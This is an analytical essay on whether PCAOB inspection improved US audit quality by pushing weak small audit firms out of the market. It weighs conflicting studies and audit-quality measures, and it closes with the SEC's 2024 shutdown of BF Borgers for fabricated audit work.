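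The inspection result is also the hardest to explain by firm size. Lennox and Pittman found that inspectors reported more weaknesses at firms with more clients. If the leavers had fewer clients than the stayers, as the argument from fixed costs predicts, size alone should have led to milder inspection reports for the leavers, but DeFond and Lennox found that their reports were harsher.

However, averages can mislead here because a few firms did very badly. Of the 545 inspection reports in Lennox and Pittman's sample, 397 listed at most one weakness. Only 29 listed five or more, but those 29 contained 39 percent of all the weaknesses. A few very bad firms could therefore make the leavers' average much worse than the stayers', even if the typical leaver was about as good as the typical stayer.

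### What happened to the clients' opinions

DeFond and Lennox followed the clients of exiting auditors and found that these companies were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from the successor auditor. They took this to mean that the successor did better work.

This has an important advantage over a comparison of two groups of auditors. Leavers may have had unusually shaky clients, or unusually sound ones, and a simple comparison of how often they and the stayers issued warnings would mix up the auditor with the client. Following the same companies from one auditor to the next removes most of that problem. Exits are also better for this purpose than ordinary changes of auditor. A company that dismisses its auditor may be looking for someone who will not issue a warning, but when a firm gives up all its public clients, they all have to find a new one, healthy or not. (The advantage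 disappears where the firm left *because* its only client had dismissed it.)

The rate of warnings could still rise for reasons other than better auditing. A struggling company may be closer to failure a year later, when the new auditor writes its opinion. Auditors in general may have become more cautious after Enron, in which case the departing firm would also have issued more warnings if it had stayed. Comparing these companies with clients that kept the same small auditor over the same years would help test both explanations, if the two groups were in similar financial health. It would not show whether a new auditor issues more warnings simply because it is nervous about a company it doesn't know.

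A higher rate of warnings is also not necessarily an improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 companies will fail within a year. The old auditors warned about 20 of the 100, including six of the ten that failed. The new auditors warn about 30. If those 30 include nine of the failures, investors are better informed. If they still include only six, the new auditors have added ten false alarms and caught no more failures. The rate of warnings rises from 20 to 30 percent in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which companies failed.

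Lillywhite and colleagues report that Christensen and Smith found clients of the successor firm were less likely to receive going-concern opinions after a merger. DeFond and Lennox found the reverse for exits. If fewer going-concern opinions mean worse audits in both cases, then a small firm's disappearance helped investors when its clients moved to other auditors and harmed them when a merged firm kept the clients. That may be right, because the old partners often stay with their clients in a merger. But it would mean that the disappearance of small firms doesn't by itself benefit investors. Fargher and colleagues, who used discretionary accruals and restatements instead of going-concern opinions, did not find that the firms that left were worse than the small firms that succeeded them.

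### From weaker leavers to better audits

If the leavers were worse than their successors, their departure raised average audit quality even if no auditor changed how it worked. The size of the gain is

**share of audits done by the leavers × (quality of the successors − quality of the leavers)**

Many small firms could leave without audits improving much overall, because so many of them had only one client. Two fifths of the firms could account for far less than two fifths of the audits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the leavers did a tenth of all small-firm audits, and that 40 percent of their audits were poor, compared with 20 percent of their successors' audits. Moving the clients would cut the share of poor audits by two percentage points. The effect was smaller still when measured by the money at stake, because the Big Four audited nearly all of it.

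The formula also assumes that the successors' quality stays the same when they take on the new clients. That may not hold for a careful firm that picks up 40 companies in a year and has to find the staff to audit them.

So far none of this depends on why the firms left. DeFond and Lennox's conclusion goes further, since they attribute the improvement to inspection. Put step by step, the argument seems to be:

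1. Small auditors left in large numbers after Congress introduced inspection.
2. The leavers had avoided oversight more than the stayers and had done worse when they did face it.
3. Firms of this kind had the most to lose from an inspector's visit, so the prospect of inspection gave them in particular a reason to leave.
4. Their clients moved to better auditors, so inspection improved audit quality through the exits.

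The second step is important for linking the exits to inspection, because the cost of paperwork doesn't obviously explain why firms with bad reviews would leave more often than firms of the same size with good ones.

However, insurance could also produce much the same pattern. Casterella and colleagues found a link between bad peer reviews and malpractice claims. An insurer that noticed this link would have charged badly reviewed firms more or refused to cover them. Those firms would then have left whether or not they feared the PCAOB.

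### Leaving before the inspectors came

Triennial inspections of small firms began only in 2004, so firms that left in 2002 or 2003 can't have been responding to inspection findings. The third step of the argument therefore has to be about what partners *expected* an inspection to find.

It is reasonable to suppose that some firms left because they expected to be inspected. A partner who has been signing opinions without doing the work knows it, and the weaker his files, the more reason he has to leave before an inspector reads them. Read and colleagues' interviews also suggest that partners were thinking about stricter oversight. But if firms left because they expected inspections, their exits are little evidence of whether the inspections themselves were any good. The same firms would have left in 2003 if the regulator had announced tough inspections and then carried out weak ones.

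It also limits the usefulness of inspection severity, otherwise the best of the measures. Only firms that registered and kept their public clients until the inspectors came have inspection reports, so the leavers in that comparison are mostly late leavers. If the worst firms left early, the comparison understates how bad the leavers were as a group. If the early leavers were mainly decent firms put off by registration and paperwork, and the late ones left because they had failed an inspection, the comparison overstates how bad the group was. Peer review reports could help show which happened, because a firm that left in 2003 may well have had one, but firms that had avoided peer review are missing from both sets of reports.

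The link with inspection is more direct for the firms that left late. A firm that received a damning report and then gave up its public company clients behaved as DeFond and Lennox's argument predicts.

### Weak auditors leave anyway

The lack of a comparison group outside the Act matters because weak auditors were losing clients before the PCAOB existed. Hilary and Lennox found that in the year after a peer review, firms with a clean opinion gained 3.5 percent more clients on balance, while firms with a modified or adverse opinion lost 6.8 percent. Clients seem to have been responding to the reviews, since the pattern did not appear in the year before the opinion came out and clients reacted only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves.

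DeFond and Lennox found that the firms that left were worse auditors than those that stayed, but this does not by itself show that the years after 2002 were unusual. A firm with one or two public clients will soon have none if it keeps losing them, so we would expect the auditors that leave in any period to be worse than those that stay, with or without inspection.

A change in who left would distinguish them. Suppose that in ordinary years 5 percent of badly reviewed firms and 2 percent of well reviewed firms leave. If those rates rose to 20 and 8 percent after the Act, four times as many firms would leave, but a badly reviewed firm would still be two and a half times as likely to leave as a well reviewed one. Average quality would rise somewhat faster than before because more weak firms would leave, but the Act would have pushed out good and bad firms in the usual proportions. If the rates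 instead rose to 20 and 3 percent, the new regime would be driving out weak firms in particular, as the theory of inspection predicts.

Choosing between these explanations requires the exit rates of well and badly reviewed firms both before and after the Act. Older reviews are hard to obtain because the institute kept only each firm's most recent one, as it told Hilary and Lennox. Read and colleagues found eight announced withdrawals for 2000 and 2001, which are too few to settle the question.

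## Does the finding hold under other measures of audit quality?

DeFond and Lennox judged the departing firms by their compliance records, their reviews and the opinions their successors issued. None of these is a direct measure of whether the accounts the departing firms had approved were wrong. In a November 2018 article, Fargher and colleagues examined the accounts and did not find that the departing firms were worse auditors than the small firms that replaced them.

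Both results can be right. The firms that left may have done less work than they should have without causing more errors in their clients' accounts. One study's measures may also have been too crude to give an accurate result, so it matters what each measure detects.

### The second look at the exits

Fargher and colleagues studied the exits of 2002 to 2004 and measured audit quality by clients' discretionary accruals and by the likelihood that a client restated its accounts. If inspection had improved audits by driving out weak firms, the clients of the firms that left should have done worse on both measures.

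In a version of their paper presented at a European conference in April 2015, Fargher and colleagues reported that clients of the firms that left had larger discretionary accruals on average, and were more likely to restate, than clients of the firms that stayed. But the researchers attributed both differences to the client companies' characteristics, not to the auditors.

A difference in clients can produce such a gap even if every auditor works the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 percent of shaky companies and 5 percent of sound ones restate, whoever audits them. If 80 percent of the leavers' clients and 40 percent of the stayers' clients are shaky, then 13 percent of the leavers' clients will restate, compared with 9 percent of the stayers'.

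However, adjusting for client characteristics can hide a real difference between auditors. A lax auditor may attract shaky companies because it is lax. Some of the characteristics, such as profitability, also come from accounts that the auditor itself approved. This problem is general in auditing research. *A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) describes audit quality as "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the client's own reporting, and suggests that the models researchers use to separate the two need better conceptual guidance.

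The two studies also used different comparison groups. DeFond and Lennox compared the leavers' records with those of the auditors that stayed, whereas the published version of the later study compares the leavers with the small firms that succeeded them. A firm willing to take on a batch of risky companies at short notice was not necessarily among the best stayers, so the leavers could have been worse than the average stayer and about as good as their actual replacements. The comparison with replacements is the one that matters to investors in the leavers' clients. The difference in comparison groups can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because DeFond and Lennox's going-concern test also compared leavers with their successors.

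### Checking the measures against inspectors' findings

One test of a measure of audit quality is whether it predicts what inspectors find in the working papers. The PCAOB keeps the names of inspected clients confidential, so outsiders can't normally run this test. For *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia had access to the names and matched 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012 with public data on the companies. Inspectors had found a deficiency in 27 percent of these audits.

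| What happened at the client | Deficient audits | Other audits |
|---|---|---|
| Restated its accounts | 15% | 10% |
| Reported a very small profit | 17% | 13% |
| Received a going-concern opinion | 9% | 5% |

Researchers treat a very small profit as suspicious because managers want to avoid reporting a loss. The first two rows are consistent with the view that restatements and very small profits indicate poor auditing. The third row is the opposite of what DeFond and Lennox's interpretation predicts, because the deficient audits produced *more* going-concern opinions. The figures imply that about two in five of the audits that ended in a going-concern opinion were deficient.

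These differences are modest, and all the public measures together explained only 6 to 15 percent of the variation in whether an audit was deficient. The results are also imperfect evidence about the firms that left, because the Big Four performed 64 percent of the audits in the sample, and the data on most smaller firms begin with the 2007 financial year, after most of the departing firms had left.

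### Going-concern opinions

The auditor alone decides whether to issue a going-concern opinion, whereas accruals and restatements also depend on the client's bookkeeping. Researchers treat this warning as a sign of independence because an auditor that issues one risks losing the client.

But a warning also protects the auditor by lowering the risk that investors will sue and reducing the settlement if they do. Aobdia suggests that auditors may therefore do less work once they have decided to warn, using the opinion as a disclaimer. He also suggests that a company in distress may keep such poor records that its auditor struggles to do the job properly. Under either explanation, a rise in warnings does not show that the auditor gathered better evidence.

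Auditors can also differ in caution. *Does Allowing Cross-Listed Firms More Freedom in Auditor Choice Reduce Audit Quality?* (2024) examined a 2010 rule change that let mainland Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong use mainland auditors instead of Hong Kong ones. Modified opinions, which cover several kinds of auditor's reservation, became less common afterwards. The study attributes the fall to excessive caution among the Hong Kong auditors before the change rather than worse auditing after it. In the United States, warnings could have risen because clients moved from less cautious auditors to more cautious ones.

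*Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (2023) found that companies that changed auditor during the year-end audit were riskier than those that changed earlier, and more likely to receive a going-concern opinion in their first year with the new firm. A small auditor that quit abruptly may have left some of its clients to change auditor during the year-end audit.

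### When twice as many warnings means better auditing

Whether extra warnings help investors depends on how many of the warned companies later fail. Suppose the departing auditors had 200 clients, 20 of which would fail within a year. They warned about 20 companies, and ten of those failed. Their successors double the warnings to 40. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Auditors | Failures among the 200 | Warnings | Warned companies that fail | Share of warned companies that fail | Share of failures with a warning |
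|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing auditors | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Better-informed successors | 20 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 90% |
| Merely cautious successors | 20 | 40 | 11 | 27.5% | 55% |
| Equally good successors in a worse year | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

The better-informed successors issue 20 more warnings and catch eight more failures. The share of warned companies that fail falls slightly, from 50 to 45 percent, but that doesn't indicate worse auditing. The departing firms had presumably warned about the most obvious cases, so any additional warnings go to companies whose trouble is harder to see.

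The successors that are merely more cautious issue 20 more warnings but catch only one more failing company. Of the 180 companies the old auditors had not warned about, ten, or about 5.6 percent, were going to fail, so picking 20 at random would catch 1.1 of them on average. These successors therefore know no more about their new clients than the old auditors did, and they have given investors 19 false alarms for one useful warning.

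In the worse year, twice as many companies fail and the successor auditors warn about twice as many. They are exactly as good at spotting failures as the auditors they replaced. A researcher who counted only the warnings would find that they doubled in all three cases.

The test is imperfect because most companies that receive a warning do not go bankrupt, and one that survives may still have deserved it. A warning may also help cause a bankruptcy by leading lenders to withdraw. Still, checking opinions against later events is much more informative than counting them. Guo made a similar check of auditors' opinions on internal controls in *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement*. After regulators punished audit firms for cheating in exams, the firms issued more adverse opinions, and the companies that received them later restated their accounts, which is some evidence that the additional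 adverse opinions were justified.

### Discretionary accruals

Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. A sale on credit, for example, adds to profit before the customer has paid. In the version that Aobdia used, the model that separates routine accruals from discretionary ones is roughly

**accruals ÷ assets = the amount predicted from company size, sales growth, plant and equipment, and profitability + a remainder**

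Discretionary accruals are the part of a company's total accruals that a statistical model, estimated separately for each industry and year, does not explain. Studies of audit quality often ignore whether the figure is positive or negative, because a company can manipulate its profit in either direction. The advantage over restatements is that every company has a figure every year, and the figure can pick up manipulation that stays within the accounting rules.

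Discretionary accruals are a poor measure for tiny companies in trouble. If a company with $400,000 of assets writes off $100,000 of unsaleable stock, no cash leaves the business, so the write-off alone moves accruals by 25 percent of assets. If the model predicted a movement of 5 percent, the company has discretionary accruals of 20 percent of assets and looks like a serious manipulator. At a company with $40 million of assets, the same write-off would be only a quarter of one percent of assets. The write-off may also have been honest, and the auditor may even have insisted on it.

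Small auditors had many clients of this kind. Ordinary business setbacks make accruals vary widely from one such company to the next, so a moderate difference between auditors is hard to detect. Even in Aobdia's sample of mostly larger clients, a fairly big increase in accruals (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a deficiency by only two percentage points, compared with 11 points for a restatement.

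Changes of auditor can also distort measures based on accruals. DeFond and Subramanyam (1998), in *Auditor changes and discretionary accruals*, found that discretionary accruals tended to reduce reported profit in the last year with the old auditor and were generally insignificant in the first year with the new one. The effect was concentrated among clients with a higher risk of litigation, which suggests that worried auditors had insisted on cautious accounts. A measure that ignores whether accruals raise or lower profit would count that caution as poor auditing. If the same happened before the exits of 2002 to 2004, it would have made the firms that left look worse than they were, yet Fargher and colleagues still found no difference.

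### Restatements

A restatement is more direct evidence, because the company has admitted that accounts its auditor approved were wrong. Aobdia's later study, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, compared fifteen academic measures with the results of PCAOB inspections and of audit firms' internal inspections. Restatements were one of only three measures significantly associated with both sets of results, along with very small profits and audit fees.

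A company restates its accounts only if someone finds an error. At a large company, analysts, the finance department and perhaps lawyers look for errors. A shell company with three employees may have nobody except its auditor, who may well miss the same mistake again. A company that collapses or stops filing accounts may never correct its errors. A low restatement rate among such companies can therefore mean either that their accounts were right or that errors were never found or corrected.

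An auditor that takes over a leaver's client is well placed to find errors the leaver missed, so the restatement rate of the leavers' clients partly reflects the quality of their successors. Good successors would have exposed old errors and made the leavers look bad, but successors as careless as the firms they replaced would have left those errors hidden, so the leavers would look fine. Fargher and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with both groups being adequate and with both being poor.

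### Compliance records and inspection results

Reviews and inspections measure how the auditor worked, so an inspector can fault an audit even if the accounts turn out to be correct. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in *The State of Audit Quality*. Auditor A does almost no work and Auditor B follows every standard, but both sign a clean opinion. Most companies' accounts contain no serious error, so both opinions are probably correct. If they are, no restatement will distinguish the two auditors, but an inspector would quickly see the difference in their work.

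Doxey and colleagues nevertheless argue that good procedures matter only because they make accurate opinions more likely. They asked 17 members of company audit committees, the directors who hire and supervise the auditor, to choose between pairs of hypothetical audit teams. A team's past accuracy influenced these choices more than its inspection record did. The group was small, and it was not drawn from the investors who rely on auditors.

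Poor audit procedures coincide with wrong accounts less often than one might expect. NACD, the association of US company directors, has published figures from the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body, on 4,668 inspected audits by the larger firms between 2009 and 2022. Inspectors judged 1,451 of the audits (about 31 percent) deficient, but only 37 of the 4,668 (less than 1 percent) led to a restatement serious enough for the company to reissue its accounts. The industry has an interest in this comparison, which proves less than it seems to because inspectors look mainly for missing evidence rather than errors in the accounts. It does show that an auditor can fail inspections regularly without many of its clients restating.

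An inspection record also depends on how strict the inspectors are. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that relaxed oversight may partly explain recent good results. Strictness matters less when researchers compare firms inspected in the same period, as long as inspectors treat them alike. But inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so a firm with riskier clients may get a worse report for the same standard of work.

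The gap between procedures and published accounts also appears in *The audit quality effects of small audit firm mergers*, which examined firms that merged between 2004 and 2016. Audit quality fell after the mergers when measured by inspectors' findings and audit fees, but the evidence was weak for accruals and inconclusive for misstatements. DeFond and Lennox's inspection results and Fargher and colleagues' accounting results differ in much the same way.

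### A failure to find a difference

Fargher and colleagues wrote that they "do not find" that the leavers were worse. This is a weaker claim than that leavers and successors were equally good, because a study can miss a real difference if it has too few observations or its measure is not sensitive enough. Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting a difference of a given size its power.

Undiscovered errors make a real difference in audit quality much harder to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the leavers' clients and 20 percent of the successors' clients published accounts with a serious error, and that a researcher has 600 companies in each group. If every error led to a restatement, a standard test would detect the difference about 98 percent of the time. If people discovered only a third of the errors, the restatement rates would be 10 and 6.7 percent,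 and the test would detect the difference only about 55 percent of the time.

To support the claim that two groups are equal, a study has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. With 600 companies in each group and restatement rates of around 7 percent, an estimated difference of zero would still have a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way, so the leavers' clients could be restating about two fifths more often than the successors' clients.

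There are two reasons not to dismiss the result as merely due to low statistical power. First, Fargher and colleagues found higher accruals and more restatements among the leavers' clients before adjusting for the companies' characteristics, so their measures could detect some differences. The part of a difference that is due to the auditor is harder to detect, particularly if weak auditors tend to have shaky clients. Second, Kitto and colleagues found that firms new to public company auditing did worse on misstatements as well as on inspectors' findings, so accounting errors can reveal weak small auditors.

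### The case for each study

DeFond and Lennox could defend their conclusion by pointing out that the departing auditors' clients were free to look for a lenient successor. In research on such "opinion shopping", described in an American Accounting Association article, 16 percent of the companies that shopped for a favourable opinion received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28 percent of those that did not. If some of the departing auditors' clients also shopped, an increase in going-concern opinions is harder to dismiss. DeFond and Lennox's inspection evidence is even stronger, because neither accruals nor restatements can show that an auditor did the work.

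Fargher and colleagues can reply that investors use the accounts, not the working papers. If the departure of weak auditors had made much difference to those accounts, comparisons of similar companies should have shown some effect. They can also say that the going-concern result rests on a measure whose relationship with inspection results in Aobdia's data was the opposite of what was expected. But Aobdia judged every measure against PCAOB inspections, so anyone who accepts his test also has to take DeFond and Lennox's inspection results seriously.

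After both studies, it is still reasonable to accept that the firms that left had worse records with reviewers and inspectors than the firms that stayed. Fargher and colleagues did not test those records, and nothing in their results contradicts them. It is also reasonable to accept that successors issued more going-concern opinions, but not that those opinions were more accurate. DeFond and Lennox's larger conclusion, that the exits improved the audits investors received, needs evidence that the successors did better work for the same clients. That evidence could come from later failures among the companies given going-concern opinions, or from inspectors' findings on the audits the successors took over.

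## Did inspection keep weak auditors out after the first wave?

If DeFond and Lennox were right that the small firms that left between 2002 and 2004 were worse auditors than their replacements, audits would have improved when the small firms left. But the improvement would last only if weak firms kept leaving and few new ones entered.

Once inspections began, a small firm with a bad inspection report was probably more likely to lose its public clients and leave the market, although studies disagree. Over the same years, hundreds of firms with no experience auditing public companies entered the market, and their audits were worse on average than other firms'. BF Borgers, a weak firm, became one of the ten busiest auditors of public companies while inspectors were finding faults in almost all of its audits that they reviewed.

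### What the first inspections found

*PCAOB Inspections of Smaller CPA Firms* (Hermanson, Houston and Rice, 2007) examined 316 reports that the PCAOB had issued on small audit firms by July 2006. Sixty percent of the firms had at least one audit deficiency, so some weak auditors had clearly remained after the first wave of exits.

The deficient firms were smaller, but they had more issuer clients and were growing faster. Hermanson and colleagues suggest that some had taken on more public companies than they could handle. Inspectors also review more audits at firms with more clients, which gives them more chances to find a deficiency and helps explain the difference in client numbers. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, inspectors reviewed one audit at a firm with a single client and about six at a firm with 11 to 99. If every audit had a 20 percent chance of being deficient, inspectors would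 find a deficiency at 20 percent of the single-client firms and at 74 percent of the firms where they reviewed six audits. Once Lennox and Pittman allowed for the number of audits reviewed, the number of clients no longer predicted the number of weaknesses. The number of audits reviewed doesn't explain why the deficient firms were smaller or growing faster, so some may well have taken on too many clients.

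Firms with one client had the most weaknesses per audit reviewed, averaging 0.48, compared with 0.08 at firms with 11 to 99 clients. Lennox and Pittman think inspectors may have looked harder when they had only one audit to review. Firms that audit one public company a year may also get too little practice at it.

Inspection results improved in later years. According to CFO, a 2007 PCAOB study found significant deficiencies at 61 percent of small firms, and a later one, covering 748 inspections of 578 firms between 2007 and 2010, found them at 44 percent. Results may have improved because weak firms left or because firms learned from their first inspection. The earlier figure probably also overstates how bad small firms were, because inspectors started with the firms that looked weakest. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12 percent of those inspected in 2004 had received a modified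 or adverse opinion in that review, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. Even at the lower deficiency rate, more than two in five small firms had signed at least one audit opinion without enough evidence for it.

### What a bad report did to a small firm

Brian Daugherty studied firms on the three-year inspection cycle. He told Compliance Week that those with deficient inspection reports were more likely to lose public clients, whether the client dismissed them or they resigned, and that the smallest firms lost clients at the highest rate. Daugherty and his co-authors also found that firms with deficient reports were more likely to give up their PCAOB registration.

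The companies that left mostly moved to another small firm with a clean report or with no published report yet. Twelve percent went from one firm whose report listed a deficiency to another. Whether that is low depends on how many of the available auditors had such reports. Suppose half of all small firms had a published report and 60 percent of those reports listed a deficiency. Companies choosing at random would then have picked a firm with a reported deficiency 30 percent of the time, so 12 percent would suggest that they were avoiding such firms. A company that chose a firm with no report did not necessarily get a better auditor, since the inspectors may not have published their findings on that firm yet.

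Lennox and Pittman found no such effect. They compared the number of clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its report.

| Weaknesses in the report | Reports | Net gain of clients | No change | Net loss of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| One | 148 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Two or more | 149 | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Firms with several weaknesses were three times as likely to lose clients as firms with none, but they were also more likely to gain them. The firms with several weaknesses were mostly bigger, and bigger firms gain and lose some clients every year.

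The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lennox and Pittman asked whether a report moved business from one firm to another, and their main measure was

**ln(1 + clients gained) − ln(1 + clients lost)**

If neither gains a client, a firm that loses its only client and a firm that loses one of its 50 clients both score −0.69, although the first has left the market and the second has hardly changed. The measure is reasonable for judging how clients reacted to the reports, but it doesn't separate exits from minor losses. Daugherty's result is strongest for firms with one client, which accounted for 157 of Lennox and Pittman's 545 reports.

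Lennox and Pittman may also have missed clients that left before the PCAOB issued its report. In their data, the report came an average of eight and a half months after fieldwork ended. A client whose own audit had failed could have heard about it much sooner, because the auditor often has to do extra work or tell management that the accounts need changing. If the client left before publication, its departure fell outside the 12 months they studied. They also adjusted for each firm's client gains and losses in the year before the report, so an early loss would have been included in the baseline.

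Two other differences between the studies explain less. Lennox and Pittman's main tests excluded clients whose auditor had resigned, since a good auditor may resign to protect its reputation, but their results held when they included those clients. They also included firms with 100 or more clients, but only 22 of their reports concerned such firms. The two studies also seem to cover a similar early period, since Lennox and Pittman's reports end in 2007 and the companies in Daugherty's data could still choose auditors that had no published report.

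Lennox and Pittman's result also fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, though the difference between firms with no weaknesses and firms with several was in the expected direction. When they allowed for other influences, every estimate still suggested that bad reports led firms to lose clients, but none was significant. Based on the two studies, bad reports probably pushed some of the smallest firms out, but it is doubtful that they took much business from the rest.

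A bad inspection report may not have caused the exits that followed it. A partner who already planned to stop auditing public companies had little reason to spend money on training or new audit software, so the firm's last inspection could easily have gone badly. To tell whether the report led to the exit, a researcher would need to know when the partners decided to leave.

Weak firms were also the most likely to leave peer review. Lennox and Pittman followed 981 firms that had a review between 2002 and 2004. Among firms with the same number of listed weaknesses, those that received a modified or adverse opinion had about five times the odds of dropping out.

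### The firms that came in

The 388 newcomers to public company auditing that Kitto and colleagues counted between 2004 and 2017 arrived at a rate of about 28 a year. They charged lower fees than several comparison groups of auditors, and did worse on every measure of quality in the study:

- their clients' accounts were more likely to contain misstatements;
- PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find deficiencies in their audits;
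- the Board was more likely to discipline them;
- they put less effort into their audits.

The first measure comes from the clients' accounts, and the second and third come from the regulator. The two kinds of evidence agree, unlike in the studies of the first wave, which makes the finding harder to attribute to a poor choice of measure.

An earlier version of the study, *Do Entry Barriers to the Public Company Audit Market Deter Low Quality Audit Firms?*, considered the argument from economic theory that regulation usually harms competition by making a market harder to enter, but may at least keep out the worst firms. Kitto and colleagues, who had identified 275 entrants at that point, concluded that the existing barriers did not keep such firms out. This is not very surprising for registration, because a new firm had not yet done any public company audits that could be checked.

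Kitto and colleagues found that companies were more likely to dismiss entrants than other auditors. They infer that these companies had hired an unknown firm for its low fee without realising how poor its work would be, and dismissed it because they wanted some minimum quality. If so, companies do correct the mistake, but only after investors have relied on the bad audit. Alternatively, these companies may have kept looking for a lower fee and would have switched however good the audit was.

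Inspections were also slow to reach these firms. On a three-year cycle, a new firm could sign opinions for two or three years before inspectors read any of its files, and the public report would come months later. These firms received more than 15 percent of all inspections of small auditors. Their higher rates of deficiencies and disciplinary orders show that the Board found bad work among them, but it could do so only after they were in business.

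Kitto worked on the study as a PCAOB research fellow, and both the SEC and the PCAOB cited it in their 2024 releases on new reporting requirements for audit firms, according to Kitto (2026). The PCAOB does not evaluate its fellows' conclusions.

### Could the gain from the exits last?

The entrants make it much harder to argue that the first wave raised audit quality for good. What happens after a wave of exits depends on a running balance:

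**weak firms next year = weak firms now − weak firms that leave + weak firms that enter**

Suppose there are 100 small firms, of which 30 were weak before the first wave and 20 are weak after it. Each year four firms leave and four enter, and 40 percent of the entrants are weak. These numbers are invented, but the entry rate is not far from the real one. About 28 firms entered each year, a little over 3 percent of the 829 registered firms that were issuing audit reports around 2007.

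If weak and good firms are equally likely to leave, the market loses 0.8 weak firms in the first year and gains 1.6. After ten years the number of weak firms has risen from 20 to about 27, and most of the improvement is gone. The number stays at 20 only if weak firms leave at a much higher rate than good ones, for instance 8 percent a year compared with 3 percent. The initial improvement therefore lasts only if inspection keeps removing weak firms.

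It is hard to tell whether inspection kept weak auditors out after the first wave. Daugherty's results suggest that, at least among the smallest firms, weak ones left faster. The fall in deficiency rates from 61 to 44 percent is some evidence that the market was not simply refilling with weak auditors. However, neither source gives exit rates for weak and good firms over the whole period.

The entrants may not have fully undone the effect of the first wave of exits, for two reasons. First, Kitto and colleagues compared them with other auditors in the market, not with the firms that had left, most of which were gone before the entrants signed any audit reports. The entrants could therefore have been worse than the established firms but still better than the ones that quit in 2003. Second, some entrants were presumably just inexperienced and lowered quality only until their audits improved.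 An average over all the entrants combines these firms with those that never improved.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a firm in Lakewood, Colorado, shows how long a bad auditor could stay in business despite repeated inspections. It was still a small firm in 2019, with 80 issuer clients, but had 168 two years later. In January 2024 it ranked eighth among auditors by number of SEC registrants, according to *Who audits public companies* (Keohane, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that more than 80 percent of its clients traded over the counter because they were too small for the large exchanges.

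On 3 May 2024 the SEC shut down Benjamin Borgers's audit firm. The SEC's order covers January 2021 to June 2023, when 369 clients used the firm's audits and reviews in their public filings. At least 75 percent of those filings used work that did not meet PCAOB standards. Borgers had staff copy the working papers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and pass them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm also skipped the engagement quality review, a check by a second qualified person that is required before the firm may issue its audit report. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it.

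Inspections had already found problems at BF Borgers before this. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports the 2017 result, the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reports the 2019 and 2021 results, and Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers* reports the 2022 result.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | PCAOB inspectors find 7 of 7 audits deficient |
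| 2019 | Inspectors find 8 of 9 audits deficient |
| 2021 | Inspectors find 10 of 10 audits deficient |
| 2022 | Inspectors find 11 of 11 audits deficient |
| 22 December 2022 | Date of the PCAOB's report on the 2021 inspection |
| 28 November 2023 | Canada's audit regulator bans the firm from taking new clients there |
| 8 April 2024 | Canada's regulator removes the firm |
| 3 May 2024 | The SEC suspends the firm permanently |

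Inspectors thus faulted 36 of the 37 audits they reviewed. They deliberately choose risky audits, so this is not an estimate for all of the firm's work. Fifteen of the 36 came before the period covered by the SEC's order.

The findings were also serious. In the 2021 inspection, inspectors found that the firm had done nothing to test whether one client's customers owed it the money shown in its accounts. For another client, the firm had tested revenue only by comparing the figure with the previous year's and with the client's own system. Inspectors found that the work was thin partly because one partner was responsible for 147 audits. Even at 2,500 working hours a year, that partner could have spent only 17 hours on each. Two people carried out the quality review on about 96 percent of the audits, and the inspectors doubted that either knew enough to do it. Both signed off through one account,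 which other staff could also use.

That last observation came close to identifying the fraud. According to Hamilton & Associates' summary of the SEC's order, one staff member entered the sign-offs for the auditor, the partner and the reviewer within seconds of each other. But in their report, the inspectors described a weak firm and did not accuse it of inventing its records. Inspectors mainly see the papers the auditor has kept, and a copied file can look like a lazy audit. They also did not classify any of the ten audits as having reached a wrong opinion, a category the Board uses when, for example, an inspection leads to a restatement.

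Secrecy rules kept part of this from investors. The public section of the report covered the ten deficient audits, the 168 clients and the four partners who led audits. The details about workloads and reviewers were in the quality control criticisms, which the 12-month rule kept secret until at least late December 2023. By then the accountants' institute had expelled the firm from its peer review programme.

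Clients had enough information to leave BF Borgers, but the firm took on more new SEC clients in 2021 than almost any other auditor. In April 2024, its largest client by market value, Trump Media, the company behind the social network Truth Social, said it would keep the firm as its auditor, although inspectors had found multiple deficiencies in every audit they reviewed in the past two annual inspections. This case suggests a limit to Daugherty's finding that bad reports cause small auditors to lose clients, though one firm can't refute it. Some companies need an auditor's signature to keep filing and don't much care about the quality of the audit behind it. BF Borgers also fits Hermanson and colleagues' description of deficient auditors in 2004 and 2005 as small, fast-growing firms with many clients.

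Canada's audit regulator acted faster and on less evidence. The CPAB's *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024) reports that the board's inspectors reviewed two of the firm's audits in 2023 and made 19 significant findings. The board ordered the firm to stop taking new clients and to bring in an outside monitor. The firm took on another client anyway and never showed that it had complied with any of the orders, so the board removed it. The decision was easier for the Canadian board because BF Borgers had no Canadian offices and fewer than 50 Canadian clients.

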